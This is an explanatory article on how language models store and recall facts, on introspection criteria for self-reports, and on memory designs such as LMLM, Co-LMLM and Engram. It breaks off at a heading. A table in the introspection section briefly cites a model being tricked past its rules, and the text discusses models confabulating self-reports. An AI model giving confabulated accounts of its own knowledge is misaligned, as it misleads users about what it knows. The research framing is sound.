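# Can a language model look up what it knows? Memory designs, weight readers and the evidence on self-knowledge

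## How a language model stores facts and what looking them up would mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. They can name the capital of Mongolia without consulting any document because training on a very large body of text left that information in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the program computes. Weights are also called parameters, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

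Researchers call the information in a model's weights parametric knowledge. Recall means producing some of that information in response to a prompt, which models do quickly and often correctly. A standard model has no operation for inspecting the stored information itself, such as a command that returns every entry under a name or one that can return "no entry". This is because of how the model's computation runs, which is easiest to follow with a single fact.

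### From a prompt to a birthplace

Given the prompt "Marie Curie's birthplace is the city of", a good model continues with "Warsaw". To do this, it first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers. The vectors are activations, temporary numbers that the model computes anew for each text, while its weights stay the same.

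Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions. The feed-forward part, often called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there, so for token $i$ at layer $\ell$

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x$ is the vector, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ the contribution of the feed-forward part. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

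In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how a fact gets from the weights into the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, all about facts that the model got right, and blocked parts of the computation to see which ones mattered. Applied to Curie, their account is that the feed-forward parts of the early layers load information about her onto the last token of her name. Attention then carries the relation, here "birthplace", to the final position of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention extracts the matching attribute from the vector on "Curie" and brings it to the final position, where it becomes the prediction.

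Geva and colleagues found evidence for the loading step by translating the vector on the subject's last token into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items. Close to half of these also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". When they cut the link from the subject to the final position in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They saw the extraction step in about 70% of predictions, so the account does not cover a sizeable minority.

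During recall, then, a model does assemble something like a partial list of attributes, and the rest of the prompt selects one. But the list exists only in the activations, and only because a name in the prompt triggered it. To study this triggering, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, compared the activations of Qwen-2.5-3B for "Which continent is Kenya located in?" with those for the same question about China. They subtracted the part of the difference that encoded the continents themselves, which left roughly the part that encoded the request. When they moved the Kenya activations to the China side along this remainder, the answer shifted, and so did the continent information that later layers built. They used random changes of the same size as a control. So part of the activations steers later layers towards a stored fact before the fact has fully formed.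 It is unclear how general this is, because a related test found no sustained effect of the request in a Llama model.

### Where the facts sit

If a model stored each fact in a specific place, looking up a fact might only require reading that place. Early work on editing models suggested that facts are stored this way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The second run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the model lose the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the first run. If the model then recovers "Seattle", that state matters for the fact.

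Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for far more of the effect than attention did (peaks of 6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that facts are stored in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which work like a key-value store. A vector for the subject goes in as the key $k$, and a vector for its properties comes out as the value $v$, with $Wk \approx v$. They then derived a formula, ROME, that changes one such matrix so that a chosen key gives a new value, and used it to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time.

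A successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored, because an edit can overwrite a model's answer in a place that doesn't hold the original fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J. ROME succeeded at nearly every layer they tried, including layers where tracing had not placed the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this to 94.8%.

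The location of facts also differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran tracing and blocking experiments on 17 models. GPT models and most LLaMA models relied on early feed-forward layers, in line with the older work, while most Qwen models relied more on early attention. But LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like a Qwen model in one of the tests, and cutting the feed-forward parts hurt recall in every family. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring activations had suggested that attention mattered more, yet severing the most important attention layer removed only 8% of the traced effect, while severing the most important feed-forward layer removed 84%. Choe and colleagues think information can bypass a severed attention layer. They do not know why the families differ.

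The most direct challenge to the idea that a fact has an address is *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). For 2,000 facts in each of two models, Hochman and colleagues searched for a smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. They gave the layers outside the set activations from a different name, so those layers could contribute nothing useful. The set averaged about six of 32 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about eight of 36 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial vector as a layer. In Qwen, 79% of the sets skipped at least one layer. For roughly 80% of facts in both models, a second, deeper set also worked. Hochman and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a model ever uses these backups when nobody interferes with it.

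Feed-forward layers remain the best guess for where most facts are stored. Ablations in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also place the strongest factual signal there, with a weaker one in attention. But recalling a fact involves a computation spread over several layers, often with a backup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, adds that a component with a large causal effect may capture only a small part of the mechanism. A survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), cites an estimate of 2 bits of knowledge per weight for a fully trained model, which would give a model with 8 billion weights room for about 2 gigabytes of unlabelled facts.

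### Fine-tuning and adapters

ROME changes weights by formula, but the usual way to change a trained model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$, then $\Delta W$ is the weight update.

For a large model, updating every weight is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition instead, an adapter, which they wrote as the product of two thin matrices:

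$$h = W_0x + \Delta W x = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output. $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, can be very small. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing before fine-tuning begins.

A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million numbers, and a full update to it has just as many. An adapter of rank 4 has $4 \times (12{,}288 + 12{,}288)$, or 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4, which cut the file saved for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An adapter is therefore a small, separate record of what a model has just learned, but it is no easier to interpret than the model's other weights, because nothing in the method ties a particular row of $A$ to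 a particular fact.

### Using a fact without reading the store

The feed-forward part of a layer computes

$$m = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I(x + a)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The activations $x$ and $a$ are the input. The matrices $W_I$ and $W_F$ act on that input, and no part of the network ever receives $W_I$ or $W_F$ as something to process. The matrices in attention likewise only multiply the vectors that reach them. The nearest thing to an exception is the very first step, where each token selects its own row from a table of weights. That step delivers the row for "Curie" and nothing about the layers above it, and Geva and colleagues found that such rows contain far fewer of a subject's attributes than the vectors in later layers.

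A standard model can use a fact without being able to inspect the weights that store it, because those weights process the model's input but are never part of it.

A model keeps intermediate results from earlier positions in the key-value cache, and later computation can draw on them directly, as a document in the prompts of *Latent Introspection* (2026) explains. The model therefore has a physical route by which it could report on its own recent activations, but no comparable route to its weights. Letting it reason at length in writing does not create one, because, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, written reasoning loops over tokens and leaves the weights unchanged. A user could paste some weights into the prompt as digits, but the model would process them like any other digits, using the weights it already has.

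A model can still have some information about what it holds, since training could produce weights that compute, from a question, a fair estimate of whether recall will succeed. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of introspection. In policy introspection, a model computes something about its own behaviour, such as the second word of the answer it is about to give. In mechanistic introspection, it computes something that also depends on its weights, such as which circuit will produce that word. They call the mechanistic kind very limited even in large models, though they left testing it to others.

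### Four questions about any look-up

A spreadsheet of biographical facts shows what the missing operation would provide. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, describe any memory by where it sits, how long it lasts, how a system writes to it and how a system gets at it. A spreadsheet and a set of weights can hold the same birthplace for the same number of years, and the important difference is in how one gets at it. Four questions bring that difference out:

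- *Can the model list what it holds on a subject?* Filtering the spreadsheet for "Marie Curie" returns every row and then stops. A language model can write pages about Curie, but each sentence is one more act of recall, and nothing marks the point where the stored facts run out.
- *Can it tell whether it holds a given fact?* A spreadsheet search can come back empty. A language model always produces probabilities that add up to one, so some city comes out on top even for a person who never appeared in the training text.
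- *Can it say where the fact came from?* A row can have a column for its source. Training adjusts the same weights on document after document and keeps no record of which one contributed what.
- *Does its report depend causally on the store?* If someone changes the row, the search result changes. For a model, the matching test is to remove the fact from the weights and see whether "I know where Curie was from" changes as well.

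Good performance on the second question can hide failure on the fourth. A model might infer that it knows Curie's birthplace because she is famous and it holds most basic facts about famous people. That rule of thumb would usually be right, but it would still give the same answer after someone had deleted the fact that she was born in Warsaw. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research finding that people's judgments about their own memory can also rest on how familiar a topic feels, with no access to the memory itself.

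### When a self-report is introspection

A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own knowledge, behaviour or internal state. The training text contains many descriptions people give of their own thoughts, and a model can imitate them regardless of its internal state. A plausible self-report that does not come from the state it claims to describe is a confabulation. If a model says it remembers Curie's birthplace from an encyclopedia article, but nothing in its computation links the fact to an article, it has confabulated, even if the article was in the training data. Psychologists have documented confabulation in humans since at least the 1970s.

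A self-report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because it depends on the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which studies whether models detect concepts inserted into their activations, splits this into four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model claims knowledge that it does not have. |
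| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description. | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it that sentence. |
| Internality | The state influences the description inside the network, without a detour through text the model has already written. | A model rereads its own strange replies and infers that someone has tricked it past its rules. |
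| Metacognitive representation | The network registers that it is in the state before it reports the state. | Someone stimulates the neurons for "love"; the model writes "I am thinking about", and "love" comes out as the next word. |

Lindsey wrote the criteria with activations in mind, but they also apply to stored facts. Grounding then requires that a model's report of what it knows depend causally on what it has stored. Internality rules out writing "Warsaw" first and then concluding that one knew the answer. That method works well in practice, but anyone reading the transcript could reach the same conclusion. The metacognitive criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence on it.

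Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Experimenters can test for it by having a second model, or a simple classifier, make the same prediction from the same text and checking whether the first model does better. Singh and colleagues argue that doing better is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold would have access that no outsider has, but nobody would say that the rule monitors itself. They compare what the rule lacks to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A user who only wants to know whether to trust a model's "I don't know" doesn't need the model to meet such a demanding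 standard.

Since lookup is not built in, researchers can try to approximate it in three ways. They can move facts out of the ordinary weights into an explicit memory with individually addressable entries, such as a database or a table inside the network. They can question an unmodified model and compare its self-reports with what it can recall and do. Or they can train a reader, a model that turns activations, weight updates or raw weights into words. A reader might describe a model correctly even if that model could not describe itself. Weight readers build on older research that, as *Imprint Reader* (2026) describes it, treats weights as another kind of data from which an external program can make predictions.

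## Models that keep their facts in a readable database

If a model cannot inspect its weights, its designers can store its facts elsewhere. Researchers have attached external stores to language models since about 2020. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. kNN-LM, from the same year, searches stored contexts for those most similar to the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them into its own prediction. RETRO, from 2022, finds similar chunks of text and feeds them to the model through additional attention.

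These designs add an external store of facts but don't remove the facts already in the model's weights. A model that learned Marie Curie's birthplace during training still holds it when a search system supplies an encyclopedia article about her, and the answer doesn't show which copy the system used. The two copies can also disagree. In tests of *KARLA* (2026), a database lookup for already trained models, the model sometimes ignored a value that the researchers had changed in the database and gave the answer it had memorised. Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026) point out that an operator can likewise delete a document from a RAG system and appear to comply with a ban on disclosing a fact, while the system continues to disclose it.

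Erasing the copy of a fact in the weights is hard, so removing a fact would be easier if the model had never stored it there. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites work on ROME, the editing formula used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, and on its successor MEMIT. In that work, masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits.

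### Training a model to look facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start of training. They renamed their design the limited memory language model (LMLM) in the conference version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026).

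Their example is a sentence that gives Napoleon's date of birth, birthplace and mother's name. The general knowledge that people have mothers and are born somewhere on some date belongs in the weights, because it helps with millions of other sentences. Details such as "Ajaccio" and "August 15th, 1769" help with almost nothing else, so an LMLM keeps them in a database as triplets of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio).

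Zhao and colleagues needed to mark these details in the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They had GPT-4o mark 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model on the results to mark the rest. This produced a database of 54.6 million triplets and a copy of the text with a lookup call accompanying each marked fact.

Zhao and colleagues then trained models on that copy in the usual way, except that they left the values returned by lookups out of the loss. The loss is a number that grows when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. If a model would have guessed "Paris" for Napoleon's birthplace, that guess doesn't add to the loss, so training doesn't push the model to memorise "Ajaccio" at that point. Writing the wrong lookup call does add to the loss, so the model learns to look up the right thing.

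When generating text, the model writes a call with an entity and a relation. A program compares the call with the database entries, rejects matches below a similarity of 0.6, and pastes the value of the best remaining match into the text.

The largest LMLM had 382 million weights. Zhao and colleagues scored it with FactScore, which measures the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. It scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for a standard model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. With the database switched off, its score fell to 12.8%.

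The result was less clear on T-REx, a test in which the model completes short factual statements. The LMLM scored 58.1% with its database and still scored 38.5% without it. A model can guess some of these answers, but Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights.

### One lookup in Co-LMLM, step by step

Triplets are a narrow format, and writing out every query in words takes time. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), by a group that included several of the same researchers, removes both restrictions. It lets any short piece of text serve as a database value and uses the model's own activations as the query.

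One annotated example begins "Stefan Gierowski (21 May 1925 – 14 August 2022) was a Polish painter". The annotation marks "21 May 1925" as a fact and attaches the question "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" and a reworded answer, "May 21, 1925". It marks the date of death, "Polish" and "painter" in the same way. A special token, FACT, opens each marked fact, and another closes it.

After training, Feldman and colleagues build the database by running the model over the whole annotated corpus once more. At every FACT token, they save the vector from the model's last layer as the key and the marked words as the value. Each entry also links to its source document. The entry for Gierowski's birth is a list of numbers paired with the readable text "21 May 1925".

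Suppose the finished model is now writing about Gierowski and has got as far as "Stefan Gierowski (". A successful lookup goes like this:

1. The model predicts the next token as usual, and the most likely one is FACT. During training, a fact usually came at this point in a biography.
2. A program takes the last-layer vector at the FACT token. In an ordinary model this vector would only serve to predict the next token. Here it is also the search query.
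3. The program finds the key most similar to the query and takes that single entry, which is what "top-1 retrieval" means. In the factual tests, if the similarity is below 0.7, the program drops the lookup and the model carries on without it.
4. The program splices "21 May 1925" into the text right after FACT and adds the closing token.
5. The model continues from there. It can now attend to the date like any other text in front of it, and it states the date in its own words.

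The spliced text doesn't appear in the final answer, so the model has to repeat what it found, and it rarely fails to. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers to questions about obscure subjects and found 45 errors. In 32 of them the search returned the wrong entry, in 12 the model never searched for the right information, and in one it retrieved the answer but didn't use it.

Co-LMLM, which uses a vector as its query, scored 21.7% on a hard factual test. A comparison model that wrote its queries as questions in English scored 7.5% and took about 13 times as long to form each query. The drawback of a vector is that nobody can read it, so an observer has to infer what the query was for from what the database returned.

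### The two losses

Training has to produce two abilities, writing text with the facts left out and finding those facts. Each has its own loss. The first is the usual next-token loss with some positions removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The mask $M$ is the set of positions left out of the loss. It covers everything after an opening FACT token, up to and including the closing one. The opening token stays in the loss because the model has to learn when to start a lookup.

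The second loss trains the search. For each marked fact $i$ in a batch of $B$ facts, let $u_i$ be the vector at the FACT token in the document, and $v_i$ the vector that the same model computes at the end of the attached question. Both have length one, so their dot product measures how similar they are. For fact $i$, the loss uses the fraction

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\,u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

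This is the probability of picking the right question for this spot in the document if one chose among all $B$ questions by similarity. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.07, makes the choice depend strongly on small differences. A second probability, $P'_i$, covers the reverse, picking the right spot for a given question. The contrastive loss averages the negative logarithms of both over the batch, so it falls as the matches improve. The total adds it to the next-token loss with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25:

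$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\log P_i + \log P'_i}{2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}}$$

The questions are used only during training, but they are the reason the search works. Two documents may lead up to Gierowski's date of birth in very different words. Training pulls the vectors at both places towards a question about when he was born, and so towards each other. A new sentence that leads up to the date should then produce a vector close to the stored keys.

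### How much the database adds

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights from scratch. The database they built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries. A larger one, which also covers a collection of educational web pages, has about 2.2 billion.

They first measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On 1,000 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, the database lowered perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 10.5 for the larger one. These figures slightly overstate Co-LMLM's performance, because the lookup positions are set by the test and the model isn't penalized for failing to start a lookup. The models ranked the same under a deliberately pessimistic calculation. Moving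 to the 2.2-billion-entry database lowered perplexity a lot on held-out web pages and raised it only slightly on the encyclopedia articles, so two billion mostly irrelevant entries did little to disrupt the search.

The factual tests can separate the database's contribution from that of the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 360 million weights, all trained on the web pages and Wikipedia. PopQA has questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 deliberately difficult questions, each with one indisputable answer.

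| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Standard model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, database off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM's most striking result is its 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, which Feldman and colleagues note is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 2, all vastly larger models. But they took those models' scores from a public leaderboard, and the benchmark's title describes it as a measure of parametric knowledge, so the larger models were almost certainly answering from their weights alone. Co-LMLM had a copy of Wikipedia's facts to search. The comparison shows that a tiny model with a good database can beat a much larger one without a database.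 It gives little evidence of how Co-LMLM would do against a large model with a search tool.

A fairer comparison is with a standard model of the same size that uses ordinary retrieval (RAG), and the results are mixed. Co-LMLM scores higher on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified, while RAG scores higher on TriviaQA and much higher on T-REx. Combining the two gives the best score in every column, so anyone who only wants correct answers has little reason to give up RAG. The better argument for Co-LMLM is in the fourth row, where the same model loses most of its knowledge when its database is removed.

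On PopQA, Co-LMLM without its database does about as well as the standard model, probably because neither has memorised much about obscure subjects at this size and both score points with plausible guesses. TriviaQA and T-REx are more informative, since the standard model has clearly memorised facts there that Co-LMLM without its database hasn't. None of these averages shows whether a particular fact is still in the weights.

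### Deleting a fact and checking that it is gone

To find out, one has to delete individual facts and test each of them. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, did this in July 2026 with the original 382-million-weight LMLM. They asked for every fact under three conditions:

- FULL: the fact is in the database and lookup is on.
- DEL-ON: they have deleted the fact, along with versions of it under other names, but lookup stays on.
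- DEL-OFF: they have deleted the fact and switched lookup off, so the model has only its weights.

A correct answer under DEL-OFF suggests that the weights still hold the fact. If the answer is correct only under DEL-ON, the model got it from something else in the database.

The audit's 12,228 deletions cover 2,038 facts, with six phrasings of the question for each. Raeesi and Roed drew 100 of the facts from the database released with the LMLM. The rest came from twelve small databases they built themselves, four variants each for countries, politicians and sports.

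| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, with or without lookup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | The LMLM's own triplets | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | Each fact once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Other entries that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

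Almost none of the surviving answers came from the weights. Under DEL-OFF, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases (about 14 of 12,228). The other surviving answers came from neighbouring entries. In one example, Raeesi and Roed deleted the triplet that gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but another triplet still listed the city as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". The search retrieved that triplet, and the model answered correctly. With a different set of neighbours, the model answered "New York City" after the same deletion, using an entry about the country's largest city.

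Recovery varied widely around these averages. In the Noise database about countries, the model recovered up to 46% of deleted facts, depending on the phrasing. Three of the twelve custom databases lower the averages but are barely tests of deletion, because the model got about 0 to 1% right in them before anything was deleted. One setting in the audit could raise the averages, because it made the program use the nearest entry even when none was similar enough. A stricter system would return nothing in those cases and might recover fewer facts.

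The 0.11% is probably too low as an estimate of what the weights retain. Raeesi and Roed counted an answer only if it matched exactly. That works well with lookup on, when the answer is a database value, but with lookup off the model tends to ramble. In the Base database about countries, when the model was prompted to continue a sentence, its output contained on average 18% of the words in the right answers, yet exact matching scored every output as a failure. Some of the overlap may be chance. But Zhao and colleagues, who accepted the right answer anywhere in the first five words, had measured 38.5% on T-REx without a database. The two tests used different facts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

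Deleting a fact from the database removes most of the model's access to it. How much remains depends largely on what else the database contains, so Raeesi and Roed put the responsibility on whoever administers it. They suggest deleting every entry above some threshold of similarity to the target, which would remove the entry for the seat of government along with the one for the capital. This would presumably also delete some entries that should have been kept.

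### Other designs with readable entries

*ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) moved the readable store inside the model. Every layer can search a memory bank of one million entries, each up to 16 tokens long. A two-stage search limits the computation this takes. The first stage splits each key into two halves, with 1,000 possible values per half, so the model can narrow the million entries down to a few candidates without comparing its query with all of them. The second stage picks the most similar candidate.

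Curated facts fill 20% of the bank and stay fixed during training. Training rewrites the other 80% to hold whatever patterns help the model's predictions. Those entries also decode into words, but the words may not state a recognisable fact.

After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, ExplicitLM filled in the missing object of a stored fact 28.4% of the time, compared with 7.9% for a standard model. With 100,000 examples, the scores were 80.9% and 56.8%. Yu and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the training data, so only ExplicitLM had access to them. The gap therefore shows that the lookup works, but not that ExplicitLM is a better way to store the same information. Yu and colleagues say the main limitation is that people must curate the facts by hand.

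*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds three memories to an existing model, such as Mistral-7B, whose weights stay frozen. Two are neural networks that adjust the model's predictions. The third is a readable list of questions and answers, each with a record of its source, and users can add to it without any model training. Since a search always returns some entry, a small classifier first estimates whether the retrieved answer is correct. The system copies the answer word for word if the classifier accepts it; otherwise, the model answers without the list.

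That classifier is useful because it directly addresses whether the store holds a given fact. But the frozen model keeps everything it memorised, so deleting an entry from the list removes only what the list added. In this respect Mixture-of-Memories is closer to RAG than to an LMLM. The more recent *Search From the Start* (2026) returns to training from scratch, and teaches a model to write search queries for ordinary passages without a special database of facts. Memory layers and Engram also give a model a table to look things up in, but nobody can read the entries directly.

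### What stays in the weights

An LMLM can only look up what an annotator has marked. For Co-LMLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 60,000 documents, and two small models learned from these to process the rest. Its instructions were to skip anything an educated adult would know. The date of the Battle of Gettysburg goes into the database, but Paris being the capital of France stays in the text for the model to learn as usual. The best-known facts are therefore the least likely to have an entry, so someone who wanted to delete one might not find it in the database.

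The annotators also make mistakes. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles, and looked over several of the articles themselves. About 76% of the annotations were correct in every respect, and 89% at least identified a real fact. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts, so marking too much is the more common error. A few of the attached questions revealed facts from later in the document, so those facts can still end up in the weights.

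The database has no entries for skills, so searching it cannot show whether the model can follow an argument or translate from Polish. This is deliberate, since the aim was to move facts into the database and leave general ability alone, and it seems to have worked. On five tests of general language understanding, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and the standard model 55.0%.

How this carries over to large models is an open question. GPT-3 has nearly 500 times as many weights as the largest Co-LMLM. Larger models memorise more readily, so they may learn more from the facts that annotators leave unmarked. Fine-tuning is another difficulty, because the database keys are activations of one particular model. If further training changes how the model computes them, its queries may no longer match the keys. Feldman and colleagues list adapting the database to a fine-tuned model as an unsolved problem.

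### The four questions for an LMLM

Neither the original LMLM nor Co-LMLM can list everything its database holds on a subject, because each lookup returns one entry and the model has no command for retrieving them all. A programmer could easily add one for the original LMLM's triplets, and a person can already filter them for "Napoleon". This is harder in Co-LMLM, because the key is a vector and the value "21 May 1925" doesn't name its subject, Gierowski. A person would have to go through the source documents.

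*Can it detect whether it holds a given fact?* Co-LMLM's search returns nothing when no entry passes a similarity threshold, which is close to the "no entry" result that a standard model lacks, but the threshold is fallible. When asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved Bob Woodward, while the test's expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, who wrote a different book with that title. When the search does return nothing, the model answers from its weights, with no indication to the user that the search found no match.

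The clearest gain from a readable database is that facts can be traced to their sources. Each Co-LMLM entry leads back to a document, so a reader can check the claim in its original context. However, an answer that came from the model's weights has no source attached.

When the annotator has marked a fact for the database, the model's report of it mostly depends causally on the database. Deleting facts from the released database cut the share of correct answers from about 46% to about 1%, and the known exceptions come from neighbouring entries that an administrator can find and remove. If the annotator left a fact in the weights, the model has to recall it like any other language model, and there is no entry to inspect.

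## Models with a lookup table built into the network

Co-LMLM has to interrupt its writing to consult a database. Other designs put the store inside the network, as a large table of vectors that certain layers read from while they compute. One is Engram, which researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in January 2026. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that language models waste several early layers reconstructing familiar names and phrases. As an example, they cite earlier research on how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The activations on "Wales" represent a country in the first layers, a royal title a few layers later, and Diana only at about the sixth layer. Since the name always refers to the same person, a model could fetch that information in one step.

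Engram has two main forerunners, product-key memory (2019) and memory layers (2025). In both, a layer computes a query from its activations, compares it with learned keys and adds the values paired with the best-matching keys to the activations. Each token uses only a few entries, so the table can grow with little extra computation. Engram finds its entries from the wording of the text alone, without comparing a query with keys.

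### The lookup and the gate

Engram looks up n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. At every position in a text, the original version looks up the last two tokens and the last three. The lookup takes four steps.

1. **Normalising.** A fixed mapping merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, accents or a leading space. "Apple" and "apple" get the same number. This shrinks DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
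2. **Hashing.** There are far too many possible n-grams to give each its own row. Engram instead uses a hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns any n-gram into a row number. The same n-gram always leads to the same row. There are eight hash functions for each length of n-gram, and each has its own table.
3. **Joining.** Two lengths and eight hash functions give 16 rows, which Engram joins end to end into one long vector.
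4. **Gating.** A gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the result enters the network.

In symbols, let $g_{t,n}$ be the normalised n-gram of length $n$ that ends at position $t$. Hash function $\varphi_{n,k}$ turns it into a row number $z$, and the row at that number in table $E_{n,k}$ is the vector $e$:

$$z_{t,n,k} = \varphi_{n,k}(g_{t,n}), \qquad e_{t,n,k} = E_{n,k}[z_{t,n,k}]$$

The joined vector $e_t$ then passes through two learned matrices. One produces a key $k_t$, which only serves to compute the gate, and the other produces a value $v_t$, which carries the content:

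$$k_t = W_K e_t, \qquad v_t = W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's activation vector at that position, $d$ is its length, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate $\alpha_t$ is large when the key vector points in a similar direction to the activations. The layer adds $\alpha_t v_t$ to its activations, along with a small correction computed from nearby positions.

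The gate is needed because the rows retrieved for a phrase don't depend on the rest of the text. "Princess of Wales" retrieves the same rows in a text about Diana as in one about Catherine. The activations, however, already contain information from earlier in the text, because they have been through at least one round of attention.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a system can compute them before the layer runs and fetch the rows in advance. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory, outside the graphics processors, and lost at most 2.8% of the model's speed. But because the text alone determines the rows, an Engram model has no control over what it looks up. It gets the rows for the last few tokens, whereas a Co-LMLM produces a query.

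### Following one book title through the table

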